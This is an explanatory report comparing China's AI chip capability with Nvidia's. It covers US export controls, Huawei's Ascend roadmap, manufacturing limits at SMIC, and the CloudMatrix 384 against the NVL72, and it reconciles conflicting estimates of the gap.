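# How far behind is China in AI chips? The conflicting estimates and the interests behind them

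## AI chips, export controls and the competing claims

AI chips are processors built for training and running artificial intelligence models. The largest models need tens of thousands of them at a time. The American company Nvidia is the leading seller. China's leading designer is Huawei, a telecommunications company whose AI chips carry the name Ascend. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted which AI chips, and which machines and parts for making them, companies may sell to China. Officials, companies and researchers disagree widely about how far behind China now is. Four claims mark out the range:

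- Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, dismissed talk of a lag of two or three years on the BG2 podcast in September 2025 and put China "nanoseconds behind us", in the wording that Windows Central's *They're nanoseconds behind us* gives.
- White House officials concluded by December 2025 that Huawei already offered AI systems about as good as Nvidia's, according to the one unnamed person behind Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025).
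- In the same month Chris McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, put Huawei's output of computing power at about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, falling to 2% in 2027. McGuire's assumptions there favour Huawei.
- In 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's chips would stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, and that Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

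These claims measure different things. Huang did not specify what he was measuring, and reports differ on whether he meant chips or AI. TMTPost's *China’s Chip Industry Only ‘A Few Nanoseconds’ Behind U.S., Says Nvidia CEO* (2025) took his podcast remark to be about chipmaking. Combs's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang issues China warning after victory lap in Washington* quotes a statement from Huang, posted by Nvidia that November, that put China "nanoseconds behind America in AI". The White House officials compared one large machine with another. McGuire compared what two companies make in a year. Epoch AI gave a delay in years for a single chip and a percentage for a year's output.

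Several of the claims could therefore be true at once. The Huawei machine that impressed the White House links 384 chips, and its Nvidia counterpart links 72. Huawei can build a machine that matches Nvidia's by using more than five times as many chips, and still make very few of these machines.

### What an AI chip consists of and who makes it

The word "chip" can mean a die or a packaged unit. A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer, the round disc on which a factory prints many dies at once. "AI chip" here means the packaged unit that a customer buys, which may hold several dies. Huawei's Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, contains two logic dies, so a million of those dies make at most half a million chips. Counting each die as a chip would double the estimate of Huawei's 910C output.

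The logic die does the arithmetic. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies beside the logic die, holds the model's data and sends it to the logic die through thousands of very fine wires. A fast logic die with slow memory is idle much of the time, especially when a model is generating an answer, because the chip must then read the model's parameters repeatedly. Both parts rest on an interposer, usually a thin piece of silicon that carries the wires between them. Packaging, which joins these parts into one unit, has become more important because a single logic die cannot be much larger than about 850 square millimetres, so designers who want more area put several side by side. Nvidia's Blackwell generation joins two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM.

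Nvidia designs its chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC, the world's most advanced contract chipmaker (or foundry), manufactures the logic dies. Export controls bar Huawei from using TSMC, so it depends on SMIC, China's leading foundry, and increasingly on CXMT, China's largest memory maker. But a good part of what analysts count as Huawei's production has so far used foreign-made silicon. Epoch AI notes that a teardown of Huawei's 910C found logic dies from TSMC and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix.

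SMIC's difficulty begins with lithography, which uses light to project a circuit pattern onto the wafer. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), whose short wavelength can print very fine features in a single exposure. According to CEIAS's *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026), China has no access to EUV machines and only restricted access to the better of the older immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. SMIC prints fine features with DUV machines by splitting one pattern over several exposures, which slows production, raises the cost of each wafer and creates more chances for errors in each layer.

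The result shows in transistor density, the number of switches that fit in a given area. Epoch AI puts SMIC's best process in mass production at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, against 224 million for the TSMC process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chips. It expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process before the end of the decade. (Process generations, or nodes, take their names from nanometres, and a smaller number means denser transistors.)

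A designer without dense transistors can use more silicon, but larger dies fail more often. If defects are spread evenly across a wafer at a density *D*, the yield, or share of dies that work, is roughly e^(−*D*×*A*) for dies of area *A*, so it falls exponentially with size. The logic dies in Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, are about 400 square millimetres, while those in the older 910C are about 665. If, as an illustration, half of the 400-square-millimetre dies worked, only about 32% of the 665-square-millimetre dies would work at the same defect density. Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason the newer die is smaller.

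Memory is the other constraint, and the tighter one in 2026. CXMT is only beginning to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in quantity. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before American controls on HBM took effect, but Epoch AI expects that supply to run out in 2026.

CEIAS places China's logic manufacturing three to five years behind TSMC and CXMT three to four years behind the leading memory companies. Those estimates are for factories, whereas Epoch AI's similar figure of "three to four years" is for finished chips. A chip can be further behind or less far behind than the factory that made it, because the gap also depends on design, memory and packaging.

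### Performance per chip times number of chips

McGuire and Epoch AI both build their totals on the same identity:

yearly computing power = performance per chip × number of chips made in the year

For a company with several models of chip, the analyst multiplies for each model and adds up the results.

Engineers measure a chip's speed in arithmetic operations per second (FLOPS), but a chip performs more of them when the numbers are shorter. The Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and 2,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers, so a seller who compares the 4-bit figure with a rival's 8-bit figure makes its chip look twice as fast by comparison. American export rules adjust for this by using total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies the operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length. The Ascend 950's TPP is about 8,000 at either length. Analysts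 often convert TPP into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (on sale since 2022) with the same peak speed. An Ascend 950 is about half an H100-equivalent.

Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 put Huawei's production at 1.5 million chips and Nvidia's at 5.9 million, about four times as many. The average Nvidia chip in that total is nearly seven times as fast on paper, which gives Nvidia's output about 26 times the computing power of Huawei's. A speaker can quote any of these three ratios as "the gap", depending on whether they compare the number of chips, the speed of each chip or total computing power, even though all three come from the same set of estimates.

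The identity uses peak arithmetic speed and omits memory bandwidth, software quality and the links between chips, all of which affect how much of that speed a developer gets. Its two factors also trade off against each other. Huawei can raise performance per chip by using bigger dies and putting more of them in each package, but then it gets fewer working chips from the same wafers.

The calculation measures a production gap, which is the ratio between the computing power of the chips that two companies, or two countries, make in a year. The ratio between Huawei and Nvidia is only a proxy for the national one, because Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu also design AI chips in China, as Google, Amazon and Microsoft do in the United States.

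The access gap is the ratio between the computing power that two countries' AI developers can use. Chinese developers can use more than China makes because they import foreign chips when both governments allow it, and some obtain smuggled chips or rent time on chips in data centres abroad. American developers get only part of Nvidia's output, because Nvidia sells worldwide. The access gap therefore tends to be narrower than the production gap, and one can change without the other. McGuire calculated that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips, shipped in 2026, would probably give China more computing power than its own factories could make in a year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Such a shipment would immediately narrow the access gap without increasing Huawei's output.

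### The controls since 2022

Some American rules are meant to limit what China can make, and others what it can buy or rent. Restrictions on Huawei came first. In 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes export rules, extended its rules to any company that used American technology to make chips for Huawei, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

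The country-wide controls date from 7 October 2022. BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) announced licence requirements for advanced AI chips and for equipment bound for Chinese factories that make advanced memory chips, or logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below. Licence applications for Chinese-owned factories faced a presumption of denial. The threshold for AI chips was roughly the level of Nvidia's A100, released in 2020.

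Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China with slower links between chips. BIS blocked those chips in October 2023 by writing total processing performance into the rules, and Nvidia then designed another weaker chip, the H20.

On 2 December 2024, the US extended its export controls to memory chips. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) set out new controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and 24 types of chipmaking equipment, along with 140 additions to the Entity List, the register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. The Congressional Research Service observed that CXMT was not on the list as of September 2025 and could still buy American equipment.

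Policy on selling finished chips then changed direction more than once. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 also needed a licence, and NVIDIA (2025) reported a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. In August BIS approved H20 sales on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. Beijing then raised security concerns about the chip.

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the processing power of the H20. The rule that put this into effect followed on 13 January 2026 and replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. According to BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), sellers must show that exports will not reduce the production capacity available to American customers, that the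 buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent US laboratory has tested the product.

US approval of H200 exports did not bring many chips to China. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told Congress that only a very small quantity had arrived, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, under import licences that Beijing granted case by case. Nvidia shipped $2.4 billion worth of chips of this generation to China in its third quarter, then stopped. Colette Kress, who became interim chief executive after Huang resigned on 12 November, disclosed the halt on 17 November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*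 (2026).

The newest rule concerns rented chips. BIS (2026) announced it on 15 November 2026, effective 19 November, describing it as a way to stop Chinese and other restricted users from getting round the export rules through data centres in third countries. According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. That threshold equals roughly 750 H100s, a small installation by current standards. Data centres that already serve such customers on that scale have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil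 and Thailand, on the ground that chips sold there may end up in China. China's Commerce Ministry declared its "firm opposition", according to Tao and Chi's *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel* (2026).

Any estimate of the access gap made before that week assumes rental arrangements that the new rule may end, though these arrangements barely affect the production gap.

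### What each side infers from the gap

The size of the gap matters in Washington because both camps use it to judge the controls. McGuire reads a large gap as evidence "that the controls are working". The chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2025) took the same view in a letter to the Commerce Secretary, calling the controls "highly effective" and asking for the evidence behind the H200 decision.

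Those who see a small gap draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that if Huawei already sells comparable systems, withholding Nvidia's chips denies China little and makes an American company lose customers. This was reportedly the reasoning behind the H200 approval. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, also said the United States could take market share from Huawei by selling "lagging" chips, according to Transport Topics' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval*. Nvidia has long argued that the controls pushed China into building its own chip industry.

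The size of the gap doesn't by itself show whether export controls work. A large gap is evidence that they do only if it would have been smaller without them, and Nvidia was already well ahead before the October 2022 controls, when China supplied 20–25% of its revenue. There is decent evidence that the controls constrain China, though. Huawei went to great trouble to get TSMC's dies and Korean memory, which it is unlikely to have done if Chinese substitutes had been as good and as plentiful. The long-run effect is harder to judge, because controls can widen the gap this year and still speed up Chinese investment that narrows it later. How much investment they add is uncertain, since Beijing had already set a goal in 2014 of having a world-leading chip industry by 2030.

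A small gap can also have more than one explanation. Where Huawei's chips came close to Nvidia's, it was partly because Huawei used components that the controls should have kept from it. This could mean that the controls are futile or that the government should enforce them better, and the House committee's chairman drew the second conclusion. A small gap in access to chips also doesn't mean a small gap in production, because Chinese companies may get chips through smuggling or rental even while the rules on chipmaking machines hold. And if Chinese developers are short of Nvidia chips because Beijing turns the chips away, their shortage doesn't measure the effect of American policy.

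Sacks's argument depends on whether Huawei can make enough chips to meet Chinese demand, which a comparison of machines cannot show. If it can, each H200 sold in China may displace a Huawei sale. If it cannot, Chinese companies will buy both the H200s and everything Huawei makes, so the H200 sales will mostly add to China's computing power.

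## How far behind a single Chinese chip is

Huawei's main AI chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same logic dies and different memory. The 950PR is for prefill, when a model reads the user's prompt. The 950DT is for training and for decode, when the model writes its answer piece by piece. Its closest Nvidia counterpart is the B300, from the Blackwell generation.

The table uses Epoch AI's figures for those two chips and adds Nvidia's H100 for the 8-bit comparison. One TFLOPS is a trillion operations a second, and one PFLOPS is 1,000 TFLOPS.

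| Measure | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia chip | Nvidia's figure divided by Huawei's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit speed (FP4) | 2 PFLOPS | B300: 13.5 PFLOPS | 6.75 |
| 8-bit speed (FP8) | 1 PFLOPS | H100: 1.98 PFLOPS | about 2 |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 TB/s | B300: 8 TB/s | 2 |
| 4-bit speed per dollar | 0.10 TFLOPS | B300: 0.34 TFLOPS | about 3.4 |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 0.2 GB/s | B300: 0.2 GB/s | about 1 |

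The 6.75 ratio is more relevant to prefill, which performs a lot of arithmetic on each byte it fetches from memory. Memory bandwidth usually limits decode, where the B300's lead is closer to twofold. These are peak figures from specifications, and Nvidia's better software probably widens the gap in use.

The last two rows use Epoch AI's assumed prices of $20,000 for the 950DT, which has no authoritative price, and roughly $40,000 for the B300. If Huawei charged $30,000 instead, the B300 would offer about five times as much arithmetic and 1.5 times as much bandwidth per dollar. Huawei would have to sell the 950DT for about $5,900 to match the B300's arithmetic per dollar. These figures exclude the cost of electricity over the chip's life.

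The choice of Nvidia chip for comparison matters as much as the choice of measure. Epoch AI notes that the 950PR, with 2 PFLOPS at 4 bits and 1.6 TB/s of bandwidth, resembles Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell more than the B300, and on those two figures the chips are about level. Huawei compared its Atlas 350, a card with a 950PR on it, with the H20, Nvidia's weaker chip for China, and claimed 2.8 times the performance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* (2026). The B300 is nearly nine times as fast as the card, which runs at 1.56 PFLOPS, less than the 2 that Huawei had announced for the chip.

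### Total processing performance, and a new chip that scores below an old one

Total processing performance (TPP) puts speeds at different bit lengths on one scale. Tom's Hardware lists the older Ascend 910C at up to 800 trillion 16-bit operations a second. With the speeds in the table above, the calculation runs:

- Ascend 910C: 800 × 16 = 12,800
- Ascend 950: 1,000 × 8 = 8,000
- Nvidia H100: 1,979 × 8 = about 15,800
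- Nvidia B300: 13,500 × 4 = 54,000

Where a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the American export rules count the highest score.

McGuire used TPP to compare Nvidia's March 2025 roadmap with Huawei's from September 2025. For each year, he took the best chip each company sold, or planned to sell, in the first half. He found the best American chips about five times as powerful as the best Chinese ones in late 2025 and expected them to be seventeen times as powerful by the second half of 2027.

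McGuire also pointed out that Huawei's newer chip, the 950, scores below its older 910C. On the figures above, Nvidia's B300 scores 4.2 times as high as the 910C and 6.75 times as high as the 950. The gap therefore grows by more than half when an analyst uses Huawei's newer chip for the comparison.

He suggested the drop could mean that SMIC was struggling to make advanced AI chips and that TSMC had made most or all of the earlier ones. Epoch AI's explanation is that Huawei shrank the two logic dies to improve yield.

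Total logic area fell by 40% and TPP by 37.5%, so each square millimetre of the 950 delivers about as much TPP as before. The smaller area is enough to explain the lower score, which fits Epoch AI's account well. But this doesn't rule out McGuire's explanation, because a company whose factory had trouble with large dies would probably design smaller ones. In both accounts, Huawei could no longer count on TSMC's dies and had to design for SMIC. Epoch AI and McGuire differ mainly on how badly SMIC is doing, which can't be determined from the size of the die.

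TPP also understates the 950's performance for some work. The 910C has no native support for 8-bit floating-point numbers, so it runs no faster with them than with 16-bit numbers, at 800 trillion operations a second. The 950 is somewhat faster than that at 8 bits and 2.5 times as fast at 4 bits, but at 16 bits it is slower, at about 500 trillion. The 950DT also has more memory bandwidth, at 4 TB/s against the 910C's 3.2 TB/s. A developer who runs finished models at low precision would probably prefer the 950DT, while one who trains in 16-bit numbers might well prefer the 910C.

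### Transistor density and larger packages

SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, has half the transistor density of TSMC's N3P. Nvidia uses N3P for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, but the B300 uses an older, less dense TSMC process. Density therefore accounts for less than a factor of two of the B300's lead over the 950.

Area explains about as much of the gap. Blackwell's two logic dies, each near the 850-square-millimetre limit, have roughly 2.1 times the logic area of the 950. Dividing 6.75 by 2.1 leaves a factor of 3.2, which has to come from density, the design of the arithmetic units, clock speed and how much power the chip can draw.

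Huawei can do little to increase transistor density in the next few years. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process, N+4, to be only 20% denser than N+3, and it expects TSMC's leading process to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's. Yet in its 2025 roadmap, Huawei promised to quadruple the 950's speed by the Ascend 970, two generations later. If N+4 provides a factor of 1.2, the remaining factor of 3.3 probably has to come mostly from larger dies or more dies in each package.

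That works up to a point, because larger dies have lower yields and a package with more parts can fail in more places. If, for example, each part had a 99% chance of being joined correctly, a package of ten parts would work about 90% of the time, and one of thirty parts about 74% of the time. A failure in a larger package also wastes more good silicon and memory.

Nvidia is also enlarging its packages. TSMC measures a package in reticles, where one reticle is the largest area that a lithography machine can print in a single exposure. It plans packages of 5.5 reticles in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and 14 in 2028. This growth lets Nvidia keep most of the benefit of its denser transistors, even as Huawei uses larger packages to make up for its less dense ones.

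### From a ratio to "years behind"

The usual way to turn a speed into a delay is to look up when Nvidia first shipped a chip that was equally fast:

years behind = date Huawei ships a chip − date Nvidia first shipped one of equal speed

Under the original roadmap Huawei set out in its keynote *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), the Ascend 970 would go on sale in the fourth quarter of 2028 with 4 PFLOPS at 8 bits and 8 PFLOPS at 4 bits. Epoch AI expected the chip to be the first Ascend to come close to Nvidia's B200 in peak speed. The B200 arrived in late 2024, so Huawei would be about four years behind.

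The size of the gap also depends on which dates the analyst uses. Huawei announced the 970 in September 2025, less than a year after Nvidia's first B200s, so counting from the announcement would put Huawei less than a year behind. Counting from when customers can get the chip in quantity would put Huawei more than four years behind. McGuire assumed that an Ascend chip due in the fourth quarter of 2027 would be widely available only in 2028, and the same allowance would move the 970 into 2029. Shipping dates are the fairest basis if the analyst uses them for both companies.

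The conversion also depends on what counts as equal speed. Epoch AI puts Huawei four years behind because the 950, a 2026 chip, has half the arithmetic speed of the H100, a 2022 chip. But the 950 hasn't caught up with the H100, so four years is a minimum on this measure. The 910C, released in early 2025, came much closer, with a TPP about 80% of the H100's. An analyst who counted that as a match would have put Huawei between two and three years behind at the time. By TPP, then, Huawei's delay grew by more than a year when it moved from the 910C to the 950.

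A ratio can also grow while the delay in years stays the same. If Nvidia's peak speed rises by a factor *g* each year, its chips are *g*^*L* times as fast as those of a company *L* years behind. A four-year delay means a ratio of about 6.6 if Nvidia's chips get 60% faster each year, and of 16 if they double. Epoch AI expected the ratio to rise from about 7 in 2026 to 17.5 in 2027 because it expected Nvidia's chips to improve faster with the Rubin generation, but it still put Huawei three to four years behind throughout. It did not find that Huawei had stopped improving, although the ratios alone might suggest that.

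### What Huawei's roadmap of September 2026 changes

At its annual conference in Shanghai on 17 September 2026, Huawei split its next chip, the 960, into two versions and brought the release forward. It now plans to release the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to *华为全联接大会* (董, 2026), instead of releasing the whole series in the fourth. The specifications below come from *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (ServerNews, 2026), with figures from the 2025 plan in brackets where they differ.

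| Chip | Date in 2025 plan | Date in 2026 plan | 8-bit speed (PFLOPS) | 4-bit speed (PFLOPS) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 960DT | Q4 2027 | Q1 2027 | 2 | 4 | 9.6 |
| Ascend 960PR | Q4 2027 | Q3 2027 | 2 | 8 (4) | 2.4 |
| Ascend 970 | Q4 2028 | 2028 | 3.6 (4) | 14 (8) | 14.4 |
| Ascend 980 | – | 2029 | 7.2 | 28 | 38.4 |

If Huawei keeps to its faster schedule, the forecasts of a seventeenfold gap in 2027 would be out of date. Epoch AI's figure of 17.5 is relative to the 950, which has 2 PFLOPS at 4 bits, so it implies an Nvidia chip with about 35. That chip would be about nine times as fast as the 960DT and a little over four times as fast as the 960PR. McGuire's figure has the same weakness, since he didn't expect the 960 to be widely available until 2028.

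Most of the improvement is in 4-bit arithmetic, however. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*, reported that the 960PR's 4-bit speed was double what was expected, but its 8-bit speed was the same as in the old plan. The 970's planned 8-bit speed is slightly lower than before. Huawei now promises that the 970 will be seven times as fast as the 950 at 4 bits and 3.6 times as fast at 8 bits.

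The delay in years therefore depends even more on the measure than it did before:

- At 4 bits, the 960PR would have the speed that Huawei had planned for the 970, which was close to the B200's. It would arrive less than three years after the B200.
- At 8 bits, the same chip would only just match the H100, nearly five years after Nvidia began shipping it.
- In memory bandwidth, the 960DT would pass Blackwell's 8 TB/s a little over two years after the first Blackwell chips, though it would have less than half of Rubin's 22 TB/s.
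- The 970 would slightly exceed the B300 at 4 bits, about three years after that chip, while at 8 bits it would still fall short of the B200 after about four.

Huawei has good reason to pursue 4-bit speed. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, a summary of Epoch AI's analysis from a week after the conference, Somala and Bye (2026) think Huawei is probably following where advanced AI work is heading. Low precision helps most for running a finished model. For training that needs 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, the new plan changes little except that the 960DT is due three quarters earlier.

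Somala and Bye still expected Huawei to remain around four years behind in chip performance until 2030. Their estimate seems right for 8-bit speed but a little high for 4-bit speed in 2027 and 2028. It looks better for 2029, when the 980's planned 28 PFLOPS would still be below Rubin's roughly 35. Nvidia scheduled Rubin for the second half of 2026.

All of this assumes that Huawei delivers what it announced. Its record on the 950PR is mixed. The chip was in mass production in the first quarter of 2026, as planned, but the Atlas 350 fell short of the announced speed. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, cautioned that some of the new numbers still lack a datasheet. Most customers may also be unable to use the new chips as early as the first quarter of 2027. 董 reports that Huawei will start selling air-cooled versions of its large 960 machines in the third quarter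 of 2027 and liquid-cooled versions in the fourth. The 2025 plan had scheduled such a machine for the fourth quarter, so buyers of complete machines will get them at most one quarter earlier than planned.

Nvidia's plans slip as well. Epoch AI cites reports that Nvidia has delayed the denser racks for Rubin Ultra, the successor to Rubin, to 2028 and may give the chip less memory than it first intended because memory is scarce.

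### LogicFolding

Huawei's long-term plan to compensate for SMIC's low transistor density is to stack logic dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. The transistors stay the same size, but two layers fit nearly twice as many into the same footprint. Huawei splits a block of circuitry between the layers, so some signals can take a short vertical connection instead of a long wire across the die. Shorter wires let the chip run faster and use less power.

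The layers need a very large number of connections between them. Memory makers have usually joined the layers of high-bandwidth memory with solder bumps, which are too big and too far apart to provide that many. Huawei needs hybrid bonding, which joins copper pads on the two surfaces directly. The Chinese memory maker YMTC already uses it in its storage chips, and most of the bonding tools fall outside the export controls. But memory runs cooler than logic and tolerates defects better.

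Huawei is using folding first in its Kirin smartphone chips. It reports that the first folded Kirin, from 2026, has 54% more transistors per square millimetre of footprint, 41% lower power use and a 13% higher peak clock speed. Epoch AI's timetable shows no folding in the Ascend 950, 960, 970 or 980. The first Ascend to use it would be the 990, in 2030.

Yield is part of the reason for the wait. Epoch AI assumes that 70% of the dies for a 137-square-millimetre Kirin chip work. At the same defect density, only about 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. A stack needs two good dies, so about half of the Kirin stacks would work, but only 1–2% of the large ones would.

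Huawei's real position is better than in that example. The 950's dies are half that size, and by the same formula about 35% of them would work, so one stack in eight would be good. Huawei could improve on that by testing the dies first and bonding only the good ones, although LogicFolding relies mainly on machines that bond whole wafers. One in eight is still far too low for a chip that Huawei wants to make by the million.

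Heat is another obstacle, because an Ascend chip draws hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone chip, and stacking makes it harder to supply that power and cool the layers. Phones sell in the tens of millions, which gives Huawei's manufacturing partners a lot of practice on small, cool chips before they try larger ones that run hotter.

By 2031 Huawei aims to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process using 5-nanometre-class transistors. Epoch AI expects such a chip to be less power-efficient, have a lower yield and cost more than one made on a true 1.4-nanometre process. Nvidia may stack logic before Huawei does. Its Feynman generation, due in 2028, will reportedly use stacked dies from TSMC's 1.6-nanometre-class process. Epoch AI estimates that two such layers would hold more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint, against 137 million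 for a single-layer Ascend made on SMIC's N+4. Nvidia's density advantage would then grow from about twofold to nearly fourfold, two years before the first folded Ascend.

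## Whole systems, software and the White House assessment of Huawei

Huawei can compete with Nvidia using weaker chips if it can make more of them work as one machine. The largest AI models run on many chips that constantly exchange intermediate results, and a chip waiting for data from another does no useful work. Designers therefore join a group of chips, called a scale-up domain, with links much faster than an ordinary data-centre network. Nvidia's NVL72 joins 72 chips in one rack, while Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, four of which hold only switches.

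### CloudMatrix 384 against NVL72

*Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the CloudMatrix at 300 PFLOPS of 16-bit arithmetic. TechRadar's *No Nvidia?* gives 180 PFLOPS for the NVL72. The table combines those speeds with SemiAnalysis's memory and power ratios and Epoch AI's link speeds, which count traffic in one direction.

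| Measure | CloudMatrix 384 | NVL72 | Huawei's figure divided by Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| 16-bit speed | 300 PFLOPS | 180 PFLOPS | 1.7 |
| 16-bit speed per chip | 0.78 PFLOPS | 2.5 PFLOPS | 0.31 |
| Link bandwidth per chip | 0.4 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s | 0.44 |
| Link bandwidth, all chips | 154 TB/s | 65 TB/s | 2.4 |
| Memory capacity | – | – | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth | – | – | 2.1 |
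| Power | – | – | 4.1 |

Huawei's machine wins on total speed because it has 5.3 times as many chips, each with 0.31 times the speed, and 5.3 × 0.31 is about 1.7. It draws 4.1 times the power for that 1.7 times the speed, so each operation takes about 2.5 times as much energy. (Published versions of this last ratio run from 2.3, in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, to 2.6, in the subtitle of the SemiAnalysis article.)

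"Comparable to Nvidia" is therefore fair, if modest, for one CloudMatrix. But it overstates Huawei's position by a factor of three per chip and two and a half per watt, and by more for the whole supply. Epoch AI's accounts of Huawei's memory use imply that the company had made about 610,000 910Cs by the end of 2025. Those would fill about 1,600 CloudMatrix machines, with the combined 16-bit speed of roughly 190,000 NVL72 chips. Nvidia sold 4.5 million chips in 2025 alone, though some were older and slower models.

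High power consumption is less of a problem in China than it would be in the United States. Patel and colleagues point out that China has added as much generating capacity since 2011 as the entire American grid has, so it can run inefficient machines. But China is short of chips, and the CloudMatrix uses a lot of them.

Comparing the systems at 16 bits also favours Huawei, because Nvidia's newer chips can use shorter numbers than the 910C can. The shortest the 910C handles are 8-bit integers. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Huawei and the Chinese cloud company SiliconFlow, gives throughput figures that imply a peak of about 1.5 PFLOPS per chip in that format, or 580 for the whole machine. A newer NVL72 with B300 chips reaches 972 PFLOPS at 4 bits. A developer whose model tolerates 4-bit numbers would therefore get more peak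 speed from Nvidia's single rack than from Huawei's sixteen racks.

Nvidia announced a similar system in 2022, with 256 H100s joined by optical links, but dropped it because it was too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable, according to Patel and colleagues. But they say Huawei's scale-up design is arguably a generation ahead of Nvidia's, even though Huawei's chips are a generation behind.

### Why 8,192 chips cannot all have full bandwidth

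The CloudMatrix network is non-blocking, which means that all chips can send data at full speed at the same time, whichever chips they are sending to. Zuo and colleagues describe servers that each hold eight chips and seven switches. Each of those switches connects to 16 upper-level switches, and each upper-level switch has 48 ports, one for every server in the machine. The links leaving a server can carry as much traffic as its chips can send, so data doesn't have to queue. Huawei reports that bandwidth falls by less than 3% when data crosses from one server to another.

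Forty-eight servers fill all 48 ports, so to go beyond 384 chips Huawei needs switches with more ports, another layer of switches, or a network in which chips share some of the links.

The cost of staying non-blocking rises quickly. If an engineer divides the machine into two halves, the links between them must carry everything that one half can send:

required bandwidth between halves = half the number of chips × link bandwidth per chip

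- NVL72: 36 × 0.9 = 32 TB/s
- CloudMatrix 384: 192 × 0.4 = 77 TB/s
- Atlas 950 SuperPoD, the 8,192-chip system that Huawei planned for the end of 2026: 4,096 × 1.0 = 4,096 TB/s

The largest of these would need 53 times as much capacity across the middle as the CloudMatrix, which already uses 6,912 optical transceivers.

Huawei instead chose to have chips share links. In the design that Epoch AI describes, 64 chips form a rack, 16 racks form a pod of 1,024, and another layer of switches joins eight pods. Neighbouring chips have short, fast connections, while traffic between distant chips passes through links that many other chips use. The advertised 1 TB/s (Huawei quotes 2, counting both directions) is the rate at which a chip can send data into the network, and less may reach a chip at the other end of the system.

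Huawei publishes neither the bisection bandwidth, which is the actual capacity between the two halves of the system, nor the pairwise bandwidth, which is what any two given chips can exchange. These figures would show how much the sharing reduces performance. If, for example, the real bisection bandwidth were a quarter of the non-blocking amount, each chip would get only 0.25 TB/s when every chip was sending to the other half, less than in the older CloudMatrix.

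This would have little effect on some models. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token, a small piece of text, passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, or experts. Developers can spread the experts over hundreds of chips, which then exchange many small messages, so how quickly a chip can send messages matters more than how wide its links are.

Huawei has measured this kind of exchange on the CloudMatrix. With 256 participants, Zuo and colleagues found that sending tokens to their experts took 152 microseconds, compared with 194 on Nvidia's H800, and collecting the results took 149 microseconds, compared with 360. However, the H800s communicated over a data-centre network. An NVL72 would need that network only for groups of more than 72 chips, and the network has about a ninth of the bandwidth of the NVL72's internal links. The CloudMatrix's advantage is probably clearest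 in jobs that need between 73 and 384 closely linked chips.

### The White House assessment and the H200 decision

President Trump approved H200 sales on 8 December 2025, after lobbying by Nvidia, on terms that gave the US government 25% of the proceeds. Bloomberg reported the next day that an assessment of Huawei had influenced the decision. According to its unnamed source, White House officials had focused on the CloudMatrix 384 and found that it performed as well as the NVL72. They had also concluded that Huawei could make "a few million" Ascend 910Cs in 2026.

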